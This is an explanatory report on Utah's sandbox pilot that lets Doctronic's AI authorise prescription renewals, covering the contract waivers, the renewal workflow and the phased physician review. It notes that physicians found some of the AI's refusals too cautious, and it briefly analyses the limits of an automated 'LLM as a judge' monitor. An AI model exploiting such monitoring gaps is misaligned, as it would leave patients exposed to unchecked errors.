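# Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals with Doctronic

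## What Utah allowed, and the background needed to follow it

In October 2025 Utah signed a contract that lets an artificial intelligence (AI) system authorise prescription renewals in place of a licensed person. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers health information through a chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (the Office) negotiated the contract, which kept the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) even after the parties had signed it. The contract allows Doctronic's AI to "authorize the renewal" of a prescription, once the system has verified it, for any patient who lives in Utah, and a Utah-licensed pharmacist may then fill the order. ABC News reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws otherwise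 limit prescribing to licensed medical professionals. Utah officials called the programme the first of its kind that any US state had approved in their news release, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

In Phase One of the pilot, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. If the results satisfy the state, physicians then review each renewal after the system has sent it, and in the last phase they check only a random sample. It is therefore wrong to describe Phase One as "without doctors", and imprecise to describe the last phase that way. In April 2026, state officials confirmed in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was still in Phase One. In July, ABC News reported that human doctors were reviewing all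 of Doctronic's orders and that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon.

Utah lets the AI renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it and it is on a list of about 190 medicines. The AI may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that the law restricts because people misuse them. A patient goes to a Doctronic website, proves their identity and answers the chatbot's questions about their medicines and medical history, while the system looks for the old prescription in a national pharmacy database. The renewal then goes to a local pharmacy, or the chatbot refers the patient to a Doctronic physician.

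A physician's name still appears on each order. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes every renewal as approved by a physician, either directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the AI. This doesn't quite fit the contract, which also provides for a physician whose only role in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. After Phase One, the name on an order will no longer show that a physician looked at the case before the pharmacist filled the order.

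### Prescription, refill and renewal

A prescription is a licensed prescriber's order to a pharmacist for a certain drug, dose and quantity, often with permission to repeat the supply. Each repeat is a refill. If a doctor prescribes 90 days of a blood-pressure tablet with three refills, the patient can return to the pharmacy three times, and the pharmacist dispenses each refill under the original order, without a new decision from the doctor. After about a year, the refills have run out and the pharmacist no longer has a valid order to fill. If the patient still needs the tablet, somebody with the power to prescribe must issue a new authorisation, called a renewal.

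Doctronic's system handles renewals, though journalists mostly call them refills, and state officials often do too. The Office, for example, answers questions about Doctronic under the heading "Prescription Refill Pilots". Calling them refills understates what Utah allowed. Pharmacies already dispense true refills without going back to a prescriber, so software that only did that would hardly have needed an exception from prescribing law.

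State licensing law largely determines who can prescribe. Utah has extended that authority beyond physicians in recent years, and Doctronic, in the proposal attached to its contract, mentions legislation covering nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. All of these are people with licences that a state can take away. The law firm Quarles & Brady, in *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, lists among its open questions whether state definitions of "prescriber" exclude AI unless a legislature expressly includes it.

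The pharmacist is the second check, and has to judge whether each order is valid and safe to fill. The pharmacist may call the prescriber with questions. When a patient asks for a refill on an expired prescription, the pharmacist usually has to contact the prescriber's office and wait, and Doctronic offers its system as a way to avoid that delay. Quarles also asks how the pharmacist's own legal duty applies when an AI has made the decision. Utah's practical answer, for now, is to let pharmacists send any AI renewal back to a physician at the company.

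Utah already had one exception to the rule that a prescriber must authorise further supply. According to the Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation if the drug is not a controlled substance, the patient is currently taking it, and the pharmacy has it on file. The pharmacist may supply 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed. Most other states have similar rules. The exception is a precedent for extending treatment based on pharmacy records alone, but a weaker one for AI, because it covers emergencies and leaves the decision to a licensed human.

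The argument over the pilot begins with how much judgement a renewal takes. Doctronic wrote in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient, or by working through a standard set of questions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, wrote that every renewal requires reassessment, because doses need adjusting and side effects and new drug interactions need monitoring. The two statements are compatible, because Doctronic was describing what busy practices often do and the Board was describing what it thinks they should do for patients.

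### The state bodies and the company

Utah's Legislature created the Office in 2024 through Senate Bill 149 (SB 149), the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. The Utah Pro-Human AI Initiative's *About the Initiative* describes it as the first state office dedicated to governing AI. The Office is part of the Department of Commerce. It studies how people and companies use AI, recommends changes to state law, and negotiates temporary exceptions to existing rules. According to ABC News, a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the renewal programme.

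The Division of Professional Licensing (the Division) belongs to the same department and administers and enforces the state's licensing laws for occupations and professions. The Office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a later contract with another health company, sets out this role. The Office cannot grant an exception unless the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. Here that agency is the Division, which would ordinarily act against anyone who prescribed without a licence.

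The Utah Medical Licensing Board (the Medical Board) has 14 members. Its *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 March list physicians, physician assistants and members of the public among them. The Medical Board advises the Division and the department but cannot veto an agreement.

Doctronic has run its chatbot since September 2023. Its founders are Matt Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam Oskowitz, a physician.

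### What a regulatory sandbox is

In a regulatory sandbox, the state suspends the rules that stand in the way of a new product for one company and a fixed period, sets conditions, and collects data on the results. Zach Boyd, the Office's director, said the power lets the state "temporarily relax laws" so that businesses can experiment in ways it is comfortable with, in remarks that Deseret News republished in January 2026. Utah calls the contract for such an exception a regulatory mitigation agreement. It signed the first with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental-wellness app that schools could offer to teenage students.

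The Office justifies the sandbox by arguing that lawmakers wrote most of the rules before the technology existed, so a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm it was meant to prevent. This argument is appealing but difficult to apply to prescribing law. The rule that only licensed people may prescribe protects patients from unqualified prescribers, but it also excludes all software, however good. Reasonable people in Utah disagree about whether excluding software is an accident of old drafting or part of the protection.

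Any company may apply if it uses AI, has or intends to have customers in Utah, and would benefit from relief. The Office's *Regulatory Relief Process* sets out eight steps, from an informal conversation to a signature. The applicant first submits a short proposal of two to ten pages, then a full one, usually of 20 to 50 pages. Outside reviewers with clinical, technical and public-health experience assess the full proposal, and the Office tries the product and tests it for failures. The relief can be an outright exemption, a cap on penalties, time to correct a violation, or protection from enforcement for a company that follows the agreed rules. After launch, the company reports every month.

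This is the procedure as the Office now describes it, but some of the checks on clinical proposals were added after the Doctronic contract. For example, the Medical Board set up a working group to discuss proposals with the Office only in 2026. According to the state, several medical professionals examined Doctronic's plan before launch, and the Office adopted many of the changes they suggested.

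A sandbox agreement affects only the state rules it names, so federal law still applies and an injured patient can still sue. It is not an endorsement of the product, and the Office or the company can end it at any time. A successful pilot does not change the law, since only the Legislature, or an agency through rulemaking, can change a rule for everyone. The Office is supposed to give them evidence, and it reports to the Legislature each year before 30 November.

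### Timeline

- **May 2024.** The Legislature creates the Office under SB 149.
- **23–24 October 2025.** The Office, the Division and Doctronic sign the agreement, which runs for 12 months from the last signature.
- **December 2025.** The service goes live.
- **6 January 2026.** The state announces the programme.
- **20 April 2026.** Eleven of the Medical Board's 14 members call for its immediate suspension.
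- **21 April 2026.** The Office and the Division refuse, on the ground that a physician still reviews every renewal.
- **6 May 2026.** The Office publishes its policy memorandum, which recommends that Doctronic encourage patients to share fuller medical records but not require it.
- **5 October 2026.** The state announces three further health pilots.

The agreement was announced more than ten weeks after the last signature, and patients could already use the service for part of that time. This delay caused much of the Medical Board's anger. The members wrote that they learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and their chair, the family physician Alan Smith, told ABC News that he and his colleagues found out from news reports in January. In their letter, they dated the agreement to 6 January, the day of the announcement. In their reply, Boyd and the Division's director, Mark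 Steinagel, did not claim to have consulted the Board beforehand, and said they looked forward to involving it more.

On its pilot page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office wrote that after about three months of operation it had two monthly reports from Doctronic and no report of a serious safety incident. It added that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits come in later phases.

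Utah's October announcement expanded its AI pilots beyond renewals, and Stevens (2026) covered it the same day in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. One new pilot handles refills. The other two cover initial prescriptions for acne and care plans for pelvic-floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually operate without human review.

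Doctronic's initial term ended later that month. The contract allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the Office says in its published answers that there can be up to two. Either way, the agreement does not renew automatically, so the Office has to decide whether to extend it.

### Three positions on the pilot

Utah officials and Doctronic want to test the system now, under supervision, because they believe only use with real patients can show how safe it is and how much it improves access to medicines.

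The Medical Board's signatories want the pilot suspended pending further discussion. The consumer group Public Citizen backed them in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026). Two national physicians' organisations, the American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians, had also warned against AI prescriptions, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

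Others, including Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, would let AI prescribe only after it meets standards as rigorous as the testing and training doctors complete before getting a licence.

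## What the agreement waives and what it leaves in force

All of the agreement's waivers are in Schedule A, which is about two pages long, and Doctronic gets no relief beyond what it specifies. The full agreement is 24 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance* (2026). Six pages of general terms come before Schedule A, and Doctronic's proposal (Schedule B) and the drug list (Schedule C) come after it. Doctronic must run the service as described in its proposal, and several of the waivers depend on its doing so.

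### Permission to authorise renewals

Schedule A gives Doctronic's AI 12 months' permission to authorise renewals. In it, the Division also promises to take no enforcement action over "unlawful conduct" that consists solely of using the AI in this way, so long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.

The Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* defines unlawful conduct to include practising a licensed profession without a licence, issuing a prescription to someone in Utah without authority from a licence or a legal exemption, and helping somebody else to issue such a prescription. Doctronic's software has no licence, so without the waiver every order it authorised alone would probably break this law. Unlawful conduct is a third-degree felony under a penalty provision reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research site, and the Division can add administrative penalties. In proceedings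 that the Division brings, the Code makes the offender strictly liable for each violation, so Doctronic could not defend itself by showing that a renewal was careful and medically correct.

The promise also covers a rule in the Utah Administrative Code against practising a regulated profession through a business that the Division has not properly licensed.

This promise binds only the Division. The contract preserves the legal remedies of the State of Utah and its subdivisions "other than the Division", and no prosecutor signed it. If a prosecutor brought a felony charge, Doctronic would presumably rely on the permission rather than on the Division's promise. That permission now has a firmer legal basis than when the agreement was signed. State law in October 2025 gave it some basis by referring to requirements that an agreement could waive or modify, but described regulatory mitigation mainly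 in terms of restitution, time to correct violations and reduced civil fines, with a catch-all for other tailored terms. The Utah Legislature's *Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy Amendments* (2026), in effect since 6 May, redefined a mitigation agreement as one that permits a company to use AI despite a law that might impede it.

### The telehealth rules

Utah also regulates telehealth, or remote care, under rules written for human providers. The Utah Code's *Scope of telehealth practice* defines a provider as a licensed individual, and the Division's telehealth rule uses the same definition. The Division agrees not to enforce these rules if the AI meets a telehealth provider's obligations. Schedule A goes through those obligations and adjusts some of them to suit software.

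| What Utah requires of a telehealth provider | What the agreement requires of Doctronic's AI |
|---|---|
| Establish a relationship with the patient and show credentials | The AI complies if it follows the workflow in Doctronic's proposal |
| Before prescribing, take and document a history, establish a diagnosis and look for contraindications (reasons not to give the drug) | The AI complies if it follows the same workflow |
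| Never prescribe solely from an online questionnaire, an email or a history that the patient supplied | The AI complies if it follows the same workflow |
| Know the medical and emergency resources near the patient | The AI complies if it follows the proposal's rules for escalation, which means handing a case to a physician |
| Keep medical records and make them available to the patient | No duty |
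| Hold an active licence in good standing | No duty |
| Meet the same standards of practice as traditional care | Full duty |
| Be available for follow-up care | Full duty |
| Send a report to the patient's regular provider within two weeks, unless the patient objects | Full duty |

The ban on prescribing from a questionnaire alone is the hardest of these for a chatbot to satisfy. Lawmakers added it deliberately. While the bill awaited the governor's signature, the legal blog Health Law Advisor wrote that the bill would outlaw telehealth prescribing in which doctor and patient never meet in real time. Doctronic could argue that it does not rely solely on the patient's answers, because it also examines a photograph of the old label and checks a pharmacy database. Schedule A makes that argument unnecessary, because the parties treat the AI as complying if it follows the workflow.

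Waiving the duty to keep medical records is harder to justify, since software can store records more easily than a busy clinic can. Doctronic promises in its proposal to log every decision point and keep the logs available for review. But logs that state officials or the company's engineers can inspect are of limited use to a patient who wants to show another doctor what the AI asked and why it approved the drug.

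The duty to report to the patient's regular provider, which Schedule A leaves in force, partly makes up for this. Doctronic must still ask who that provider is and send them a record or report within two weeks unless the patient declines.

The agreement has at least one drafting gap. Telehealth law requires providers to act within the scope of their licence, and Schedule A doesn't exempt the AI, which has no licence, from that requirement. If the agreement is read literally, the AI could never meet the condition for the Division's promise. The parties can't have meant that, and the Division is unlikely to read it that way.

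### The named prescriber

A doctor who put their name on orders they had never looked at would ordinarily risk their licence. Utah forbids licensees from knowingly letting someone else use their authority to practise. Its definition of unprofessional conduct also includes issuing a prescription, or helping to issue one, without first obtaining enough information to establish a diagnosis and identify contraindications.

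The Division agrees not to enforce these rules against a Doctronic clinician whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, in reliance on the AI. The clinician must also have no direct dealings with the patient or with another health care provider. This waiver covers the general conduct rules and the separate ones for several professions, among them nurses, psychologists, physicians and physician assistants. (The contract cites the sections for physicians and physician assistants under title 59 of the Code, when they are in title 58. The links in the document lead to the right place.)

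A clinician therefore keeps this protection by staying out of the case. One who phones the patient or answers a pharmacist's question about the order is apparently no longer covered by the waiver, and the ordinary rules apply again. This makes some sense, because doctors who exercise judgement should answer for it as doctors. But it also gives a cautious named prescriber a reason not to intervene when a renewal looks doubtful.

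The waiver should hardly matter in Phase One, because a physician who reviews and approves a renewal does more than lend their name to it. It starts to matter when the AI sends orders before anyone has reviewed them.

Under Doctronic's agreement, the licensing standards remain in the Code, but the agency that enforces them has promised not to apply them to a clinician whose only role is to be named on the order. The Office's published answers about clinical pilots describe licensed professionals as responsible for what the tool does and the licensing standards that apply to them as "untouched". For Doctronic, this is true only in a narrow sense. An injured patient could still try to sue a clinician in that role, but how such a case would go is unsettled.

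### The laws that still apply

Doctronic remains subject to every federal, state and local law that the agreement does not expressly waive, including any that change during the pilot. If a change makes part of the agreement unenforceable, the Office may require an amendment. If the parties cannot agree on one, the agreement ends as of the day the new law took effect.

A state cannot waive federal law, and the contract contains no such waiver. Doctronic must obtain any permit that another federal, state or local agency requires, and the contract does not settle whether federal law allows the service at all. Press accounts have sometimes been unclear about this. The summary at the top of KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by the Utah station, says that officials waived both state and federal requirements.

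The contract also leaves privacy law in force, stating in three places that it waives no law on privacy, cybersecurity or disclosure. The main federal statute is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). The law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* highlights HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which limits how much health information a company may use for a given task.

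Patients also keep whatever legal remedies they already had against Doctronic.

The agreement does not change the rules for the company's other services, including its general health chatbot and its $39 video visits. Any clinician who deals directly with a Utah patient by telehealth must be a properly licensed provider, so ordinary telehealth law applies once the AI passes a patient to a doctor.

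### Neither a licence nor an endorsement

The agreement gives Doctronic permission for one task and a promise from one agency, both of which end when the agreement does. Doctronic does not have the legal status that comes with a professional licence, which the state normally needs grounds and a formal process to take away. Under the Utah Code's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act*, a company in the sandbox has no expectation of a property right or a licence to take part.

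The contract is vague about whether the Division can act on conduct from the pilot after the agreement ends. The Division agrees not to act on unlawful conduct "during the period" of the pilot. This could mean that it will never act on renewals from those 12 months, or only that it will not act until the 12 months are over. The first reading is more natural, because few companies would take part if the state could later penalise them for what it had allowed.

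Without the relief in its agreement, Doctronic would risk felony charges if it let its AI authorise renewals alone. The relief is short, and lawyers writing in the National Law Review thought it looked minimal on its face, but "minimal" understates its effect. They also called agreements of this kind "not quite a safe harbor from all liability".

One clause also disclaims any endorsement or approval of the company's use of AI, but Utah's publicity has been less careful. The headline of the state's January announcement called the arrangement a "groundbreaking partnership", and the Office's page on the pilot begins by saying that the Office has "approved a new pilot program". Officials could fairly reply that they approved a test, not a product, but a patient who reads the page may miss the difference. The contract does bar Doctronic from mentioning the agreement in advertising, media or promotional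 material without the Office's written consent.

### What Doctronic must do in return

Before the AI goes any further with a request for a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient four pieces of information:

- the company's name and contact details;
- the fact that the patient is dealing with generative AI;
- exactly how the company will use and share their data, including the conversation itself;
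- how to complain to the Office.

The patient has to acknowledge these before using the service. Doctronic also commits in its proposal to notify patients about the programme, obtain their consent and let them ask for a human physician at any point. Neither list includes a plain statement that the pharmacy may fill the request before any doctor looks at it. That statement would be false in Phase One, but many patients in the later phases would presumably want to know it.

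Doctronic may not sell user data or use it for advertising or other commercial purposes, even after removing names and other identifying details. It must protect the data to the standard that Utah sets for government bodies. The contract doesn't expressly forbid the company from training its AI on patient data. According to Sheppard Mullin, Doctronic has said publicly that it will not use patient data to train future models. But in its proposal, which is part of the contract, the company promises "feedback loops that incorporate clinical outcomes into AI training protocols". The two commitments may be compatible if Doctronic feeds back only overall results, but the contract doesn't make clear whether it will.

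Doctronic must also report to the Office every month how many renewal requests the AI accepted and how many it denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. Reporting acceptances and denials separately is sensible because wrong approvals and wrong refusals harm patients in different ways, and a single agreement rate could hide either. The report also covers complaints and trends that the company's doctors have noticed, and includes excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, with personal details removed.

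Doctronic must report the benchmark results for each phase, any complaint it receives, and any adverse health outcome from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The reporting section sets no deadline for this and does not require Doctronic to contact patients afterwards to find out how they fared. A patient who goes to an emergency room with a side effect may never tell Doctronic, which would then have nothing to report. Utah set stricter terms in later agreements for AI pilots in acne and pelvic-floor therapy, where the Office requires companies to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and such a report immediately returns the system to full human review.

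The Office can relax these duties in writing, and it has narrowed the reporting in practice. On its pilot page, the Office describes Doctronic's first two monthly reports as in "substantial compliance" with the contract and explains that the two sides agreed to collect core safety data first and add economic and public-health outcomes later. That order is reasonable, but it delays evidence on whether the pilot helps anyone.

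The contract has no audit clause, so in the early months the state depended largely on what the company chose to report or what officials thought to ask for. The Legislature's 2026 amendments require the Office to audit every participant regularly while its agreement is in effect.

Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic owes a final report that covers any harm to users, lawsuits and complaints.

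Doctronic must also indemnify the Office, the Division, and their officers and employees, covering the cost of any claim against them that arises from its work under the agreement. This protects public money but does not directly help an injured patient. Separately, under state law, Utah is not responsible for losses that arise from a company's participation in the sandbox.

If Doctronic fails in its duties, the Office may demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the Office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement becomes void and the Division can pursue its normal remedies. The statute is harsher. It lets the Office immediately remove a company that breaks the law or its agreement, and the company then faces all applicable civil and criminal penalties.

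### Changing, ending or extending the agreement

Either the Office or Doctronic can end the agreement without giving a reason, and Doctronic loses its protection as soon as it receives notice. Doctronic therefore has a clear idea of what it may do but no assurance of how long the permission will last, although Margaret Woolley Busse, who heads the Department of Commerce, said in the Office's January announcement that Utah's approach gives companies the "certainty necessary" to develop their products.

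The Division set aside its own rules for the pilot but cannot terminate the agreement on its own. If its director lost confidence in the pilot, he would have to persuade the Office to end it or show that Doctronic had broken the terms. The contract also doesn't provide for a wind-down, so patients who rely on the service could lose it at short notice.

In their April letter to the Medical Board, state officials claimed "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot" if it misses its safety benchmarks. The Utah Department of Commerce understated its power to cancel, since the Office needs no reason to do so. Modifying the pilot is less simple, because changes to the agreement itself must be in writing and signed by both sides. But the Office can require Doctronic to follow further safeguards, and its director can approve written amendments to the proposal after consulting the Division.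 In practice, a company that refused a change would risk termination.

Doctronic must ask for an extension at least 30 days before the initial term ends. The contract and the Office's published answers differ on how many extensions it can have because the law changed after the parties signed. The statute allowed only one in 2025, and the 2026 amendments allow two. The contract still has the older wording, so a second extension would probably require amending it.

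The Office has wide discretion over such a request. Under the Utah Administrative Code's *Regulatory Mitigation*, as it stood in January 2025, the Office may consider whether the company's participation has benefited the sandbox, how much more the state could learn, and whether new AI legislation is coming. It may also consider any other relevant factor and refuse for any lawful reason. The rule doesn't list patient safety, so the Office would have to consider it as an "other relevant factor". That omission is odd for a medical pilot, though the rule covers AI in every industry.

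The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Revisions* (2025) set the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, the law behind the sandbox, to expire on 1 July 2027. A full twelve-month extension would carry Doctronic's agreement into late October 2027, almost four months after the Office's authority lapses, unless lawmakers move the expiry date again.

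## How a renewal request is decided, and how much physicians review

Doctronic's proposal, which is Schedule B of its contract with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, describes each step between a patient's request and the pharmacy. Doctronic calls the system "multi-agent", meaning that several AI programs with different tasks work on the same request.

### The steps of a request

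A patient first opens a free account on Doctronic's website. An outside identity service, likely CLEAR or ID.me according to the proposal, then confirms who they are. The service must meet a federal standard called IAL2, which requires people to supply evidence of their identity and show that it belongs to them. The identity check also stops anyone from collecting extra medication through several accounts. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), the system uses geolocation to confirm that the patient is in Utah, and patients repeat the identity and location checks with every request.

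Next, the patient photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the prescribing details, and matches the name on the label to the patient's verified identity. If the software cannot do this, the patient gets an email address for technical support, and no physician takes over the request. Doctronic's public list of steps leaves out the photograph, perhaps only because the list is shortened. The contract requires it, and the company would need the Office's written approval to drop it.

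The system then queries Surescripts, the national network that holds patients' prescription and pharmacy fill histories, to check whether the prescription in the photograph is the latest one. If there is a newer one, for example at a different dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah.

If the prescription is current, the chatbot interviews the patient. The proposal divides the interview into eight parts:

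1. the exact name of the drug, its dose, how often the patient takes it and by what route;
2. the condition it treats;
3. how well it is working;
4. new side effects or changes in the patient's response;
5. harmful interactions with other medicines and supplements;
6. recent changes in chronic conditions, new medical events, and whether the patient has had the laboratory tests that the drug calls for;
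7. allergies;
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

The system can check some of this against other sources. Doctronic uses First Databank, a commercial drug database, to screen for interactions, allergies and contraindications, so this part of the decision doesn't rest on the chatbot's judgement alone. But only the patient can tell it whether the drug still works, or about a new side effect or over-the-counter supplement. The proposal requires the system to ask whether the patient has had laboratory tests and does not mention the results.

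The system then applies "evidence-based clinical guidelines" to decide whether a renewal is appropriate. The proposal does not name these guidelines or give the rules Doctronic derived from them, so an outsider cannot tell from the contract which answers would lead to a refusal.

An approved renewal is marked as coming from an AI system and goes electronically to the Utah pharmacy the patient chose. Patients can renew each drug only a limited number of times before they must see a Utah-licensed clinician, in person or by video. The contract gives no figure and leaves the limit to the accepted standard of care for each drug.

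The doctor who wrote the original prescription may never hear about the renewal. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company doesn't alert primary care providers and leaves patients to tell them. This appears to conflict with Doctronic's duty to send the patient's regular provider a report, which the agreement left in force. Doctronic does send its data to Surescripts, where other providers' record systems can find it. A doctor would have to look up the entry, though, and most have no reason to do that for a patient who hasn't called. Doctronic might still argue that the entry counts as the report.

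In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also recommended that Doctronic suggest retrieving a patient's full medical record or booking a free telehealth appointment on the patient's first or second visit. If the patient declined, the system would record why. The State of Utah's undated slides for the Medical Board, *Healthcare AI*, list improved record requirements among the "pilot enhancements". The Office's published list of contract changes does not include these requirements, so it is unclear whether patients see this step yet.

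### A lisinopril renewal, with and without a conflict

Lisinopril, a common tablet for high blood pressure, is on the list of drugs the system may renew. Suppose a woman in Moab has taken 10 mg a day for two years and has run out of refills. She verifies her identity and photographs the bottle, and the label matches the latest prescription in Surescripts.

The proposal gives only the eight headings, but for this drug the questions would have to cover well-known risks. The chatbot would ask whether her blood pressure is under control and whether she has had a persistent cough or facial swelling, which are side effects of lisinopril. It would also ask about pregnancy, kidney disease, and whether she takes potassium supplements or anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can be dangerous when taken with lisinopril. Her answers raise no concern, and the system recommends a 90-day renewal.

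In Phase One, a physician reads each patient's case and approves the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, the renewal goes to the pharmacy immediately, and a physician reads the case afterwards. In Phase Three, physicians read 5% to 10% of cases.

Now suppose that the bottle in her photograph is an old one, and Surescripts shows that a cardiologist prescribed 20 mg six weeks ago. The system must not renew the 10 mg tablets or choose the higher dose itself. It has to pass the case to a physician, who can ask her what happened. If she picked up the wrong bottle, 20 mg is probably right. But if the higher dose made her dizzy and she went back to the old tablets without telling anyone, 20 mg could cause a fall. The photograph and pharmacy record can't show which happened. The check also works only if the cardiologist's prescription reached Surescripts.

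### Three routes to a physician

The system must automatically escalate a case if there is a newer prescription, if it receives conflicting information, if the patient's condition suggests that the drug may be causing complications, or if the case falls outside the guidelines. It must also escalate cases whose clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", which the contract doesn't specify. State officials could easily test whether the system catches a changed dose, but would find it much harder to test whether it recognises complexity without knowing where Doctronic set the threshold.

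Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says they need not give a reason. The price is less clear. In its published answers about the newer pilots, the Office describes a free telehealth consultation, available at any hour, for patients "in any active pilot". Doctronic quotes $39 or the patient's insurance copay for a video visit. At launch, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported that patients whose prescription the chatbot found ineligible could get a code for a free visit. If Doctronic limits the free visit to those patients, someone who just prefers a human would have to pay, and the option would be more limited than the contract suggests.

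The third route starts with the pharmacist, who can send any AI renewal to a Doctronic physician over a clinical concern. The company must provide a direct line for this, and it can give the pharmacist the original prescriber's details on request. The AI marking on the order helps because a pharmacist who saw only the physician's name would have no reason to treat the order differently from any other.

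The system seems to refer most patients whose renewals it refuses to a doctor. When an Axios reporter in Salt Lake City tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the system denied the request and transferred them to a video chat with a doctor. The reporter had refilled the prescription recently and eventually declined the renewal. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system did not recommend renewal in 28% of cases in the first five months, and physicians then assessed these escalated cases.

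### Automated monitoring

Doctronic also runs its own monitoring software alongside the system. One part checks for signs of medication errors, dangerous interactions or a worsening condition, and brings in a physician immediately if it finds any. Another checks for hallucinations (false or unfounded statements that an AI presents as fact) and for responses that depart from medical guidelines.

The proposal also provides for an "LLM as a judge" to review every patient interaction, while physicians in Phase Three will read only a small share of them. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of AI that powers chatbots. Engineers give a second model the text of a conversation and a set of criteria, and it grades how well the first model did.

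The two models may make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both, and the proposal doesn't identify either of them. The judge reviews the same conversation as the first model, so it cannot detect a drug the patient forgot to mention. The proposal also doesn't specify whether the judge finishes its review before the order goes out. These limits matter little while a physician approves every renewal. But in Phase Three, for at least nine out of ten renewals, only the automated checks and the pharmacist will be able to stop a mistaken approval before it reaches the patient.

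Doctronic may keep changing the system during the pilot. The proposal provides for regular updates to the system's guidelines and safety settings. Adam Oskowitz, the company's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that it could "tune the system" to approve more requests after physicians found some of its refusals too cautious. Such adjustments are normal in a trial, but the proposal doesn't require the count of reviewed cases to restart after an update, so the version that qualifies for lighter review may differ from the one later used under it.

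### Physician review in three phases

The signed contract sets the phases by number of patients.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | What Doctronic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the order goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the AI approves; concordance (how often physician and AI agree); successful transmission to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
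| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and the time from request to transmission |

In the first two phases, physicians use the information the AI collected to assess whether the decision was clinically appropriate, whether the AI took an accurate medication history, and how well it screened for interactions and reasoned about symptoms. They can notice that the AI failed to ask about kidney disease, for example, but they would have to contact the patient to check whether the answers were truthful.

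If the reviewing physician doesn't approve a renewal, they request more information and a second physician looks at the case, according to Fierce Healthcare. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing told the Medical Board that disagreements between the AI and a physician also get a risk score under an established academic method. Doctronic's physicians provide the data from these reviews, but the Office has started an independent review.

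The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, but it doesn't set the concordance rate that the AI must reach before Phase Two or the number of serious errors that would keep it in Phase One. The Office makes that decision using its own judgement of the data. Officials told the Board only that the system must first demonstrate "consistent safety". Utah set specific thresholds for its later acne pilot, where the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and never miss a hard stop, meaning a condition that should always block a prescription.

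One of the measures, the share of requests that the AI approves, is also a poor guide to safety because a system that approved everything would score highest. The Office writes in its published answers that a company gains nothing by escalating less, but Doctronic's system would score higher on this measure if it escalated fewer requests. The figure is useful only alongside the concordance rate.

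Phase Two is the larger change for patients. A physician still reviews every renewal, but the pharmacist may already have dispensed the drug. State officials say this review happens "soon after" the system issues the prescription, but the contract sets no deadline for it and no procedure for recalling an order that the physician would have refused. A delay of several days would rarely harm someone who has taken the same tablet for years, but it could if they have just started another drug that interacts with it.

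In Phase Three, physicians would review 50 to 100 renewals in a month with 1,000. Doctronic must also analyse the escalated cases every quarter and the system's overall performance every year. The service was live for less than a year of the first term, so the first yearly analysis would not have been due before the term ended.

Physicians review enough cases to detect common errors but not rare ones. If they found no serious error in 250 cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence. After 1,250 cases without a serious error, the upper limit would fall to about 0.24%, or roughly one renewal in 400.

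In Phase Two, the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, and the state's April letter to the Medical Board is consistent with this. Press accounts have described much lighter review. Fierce Healthcare's launch report, *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*, reported that Doctronic would sample 10% of cases after the first 250 refills, and the outlet repeated the figure in its later article. The 10% sample applies in Phase Three.

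### 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per group

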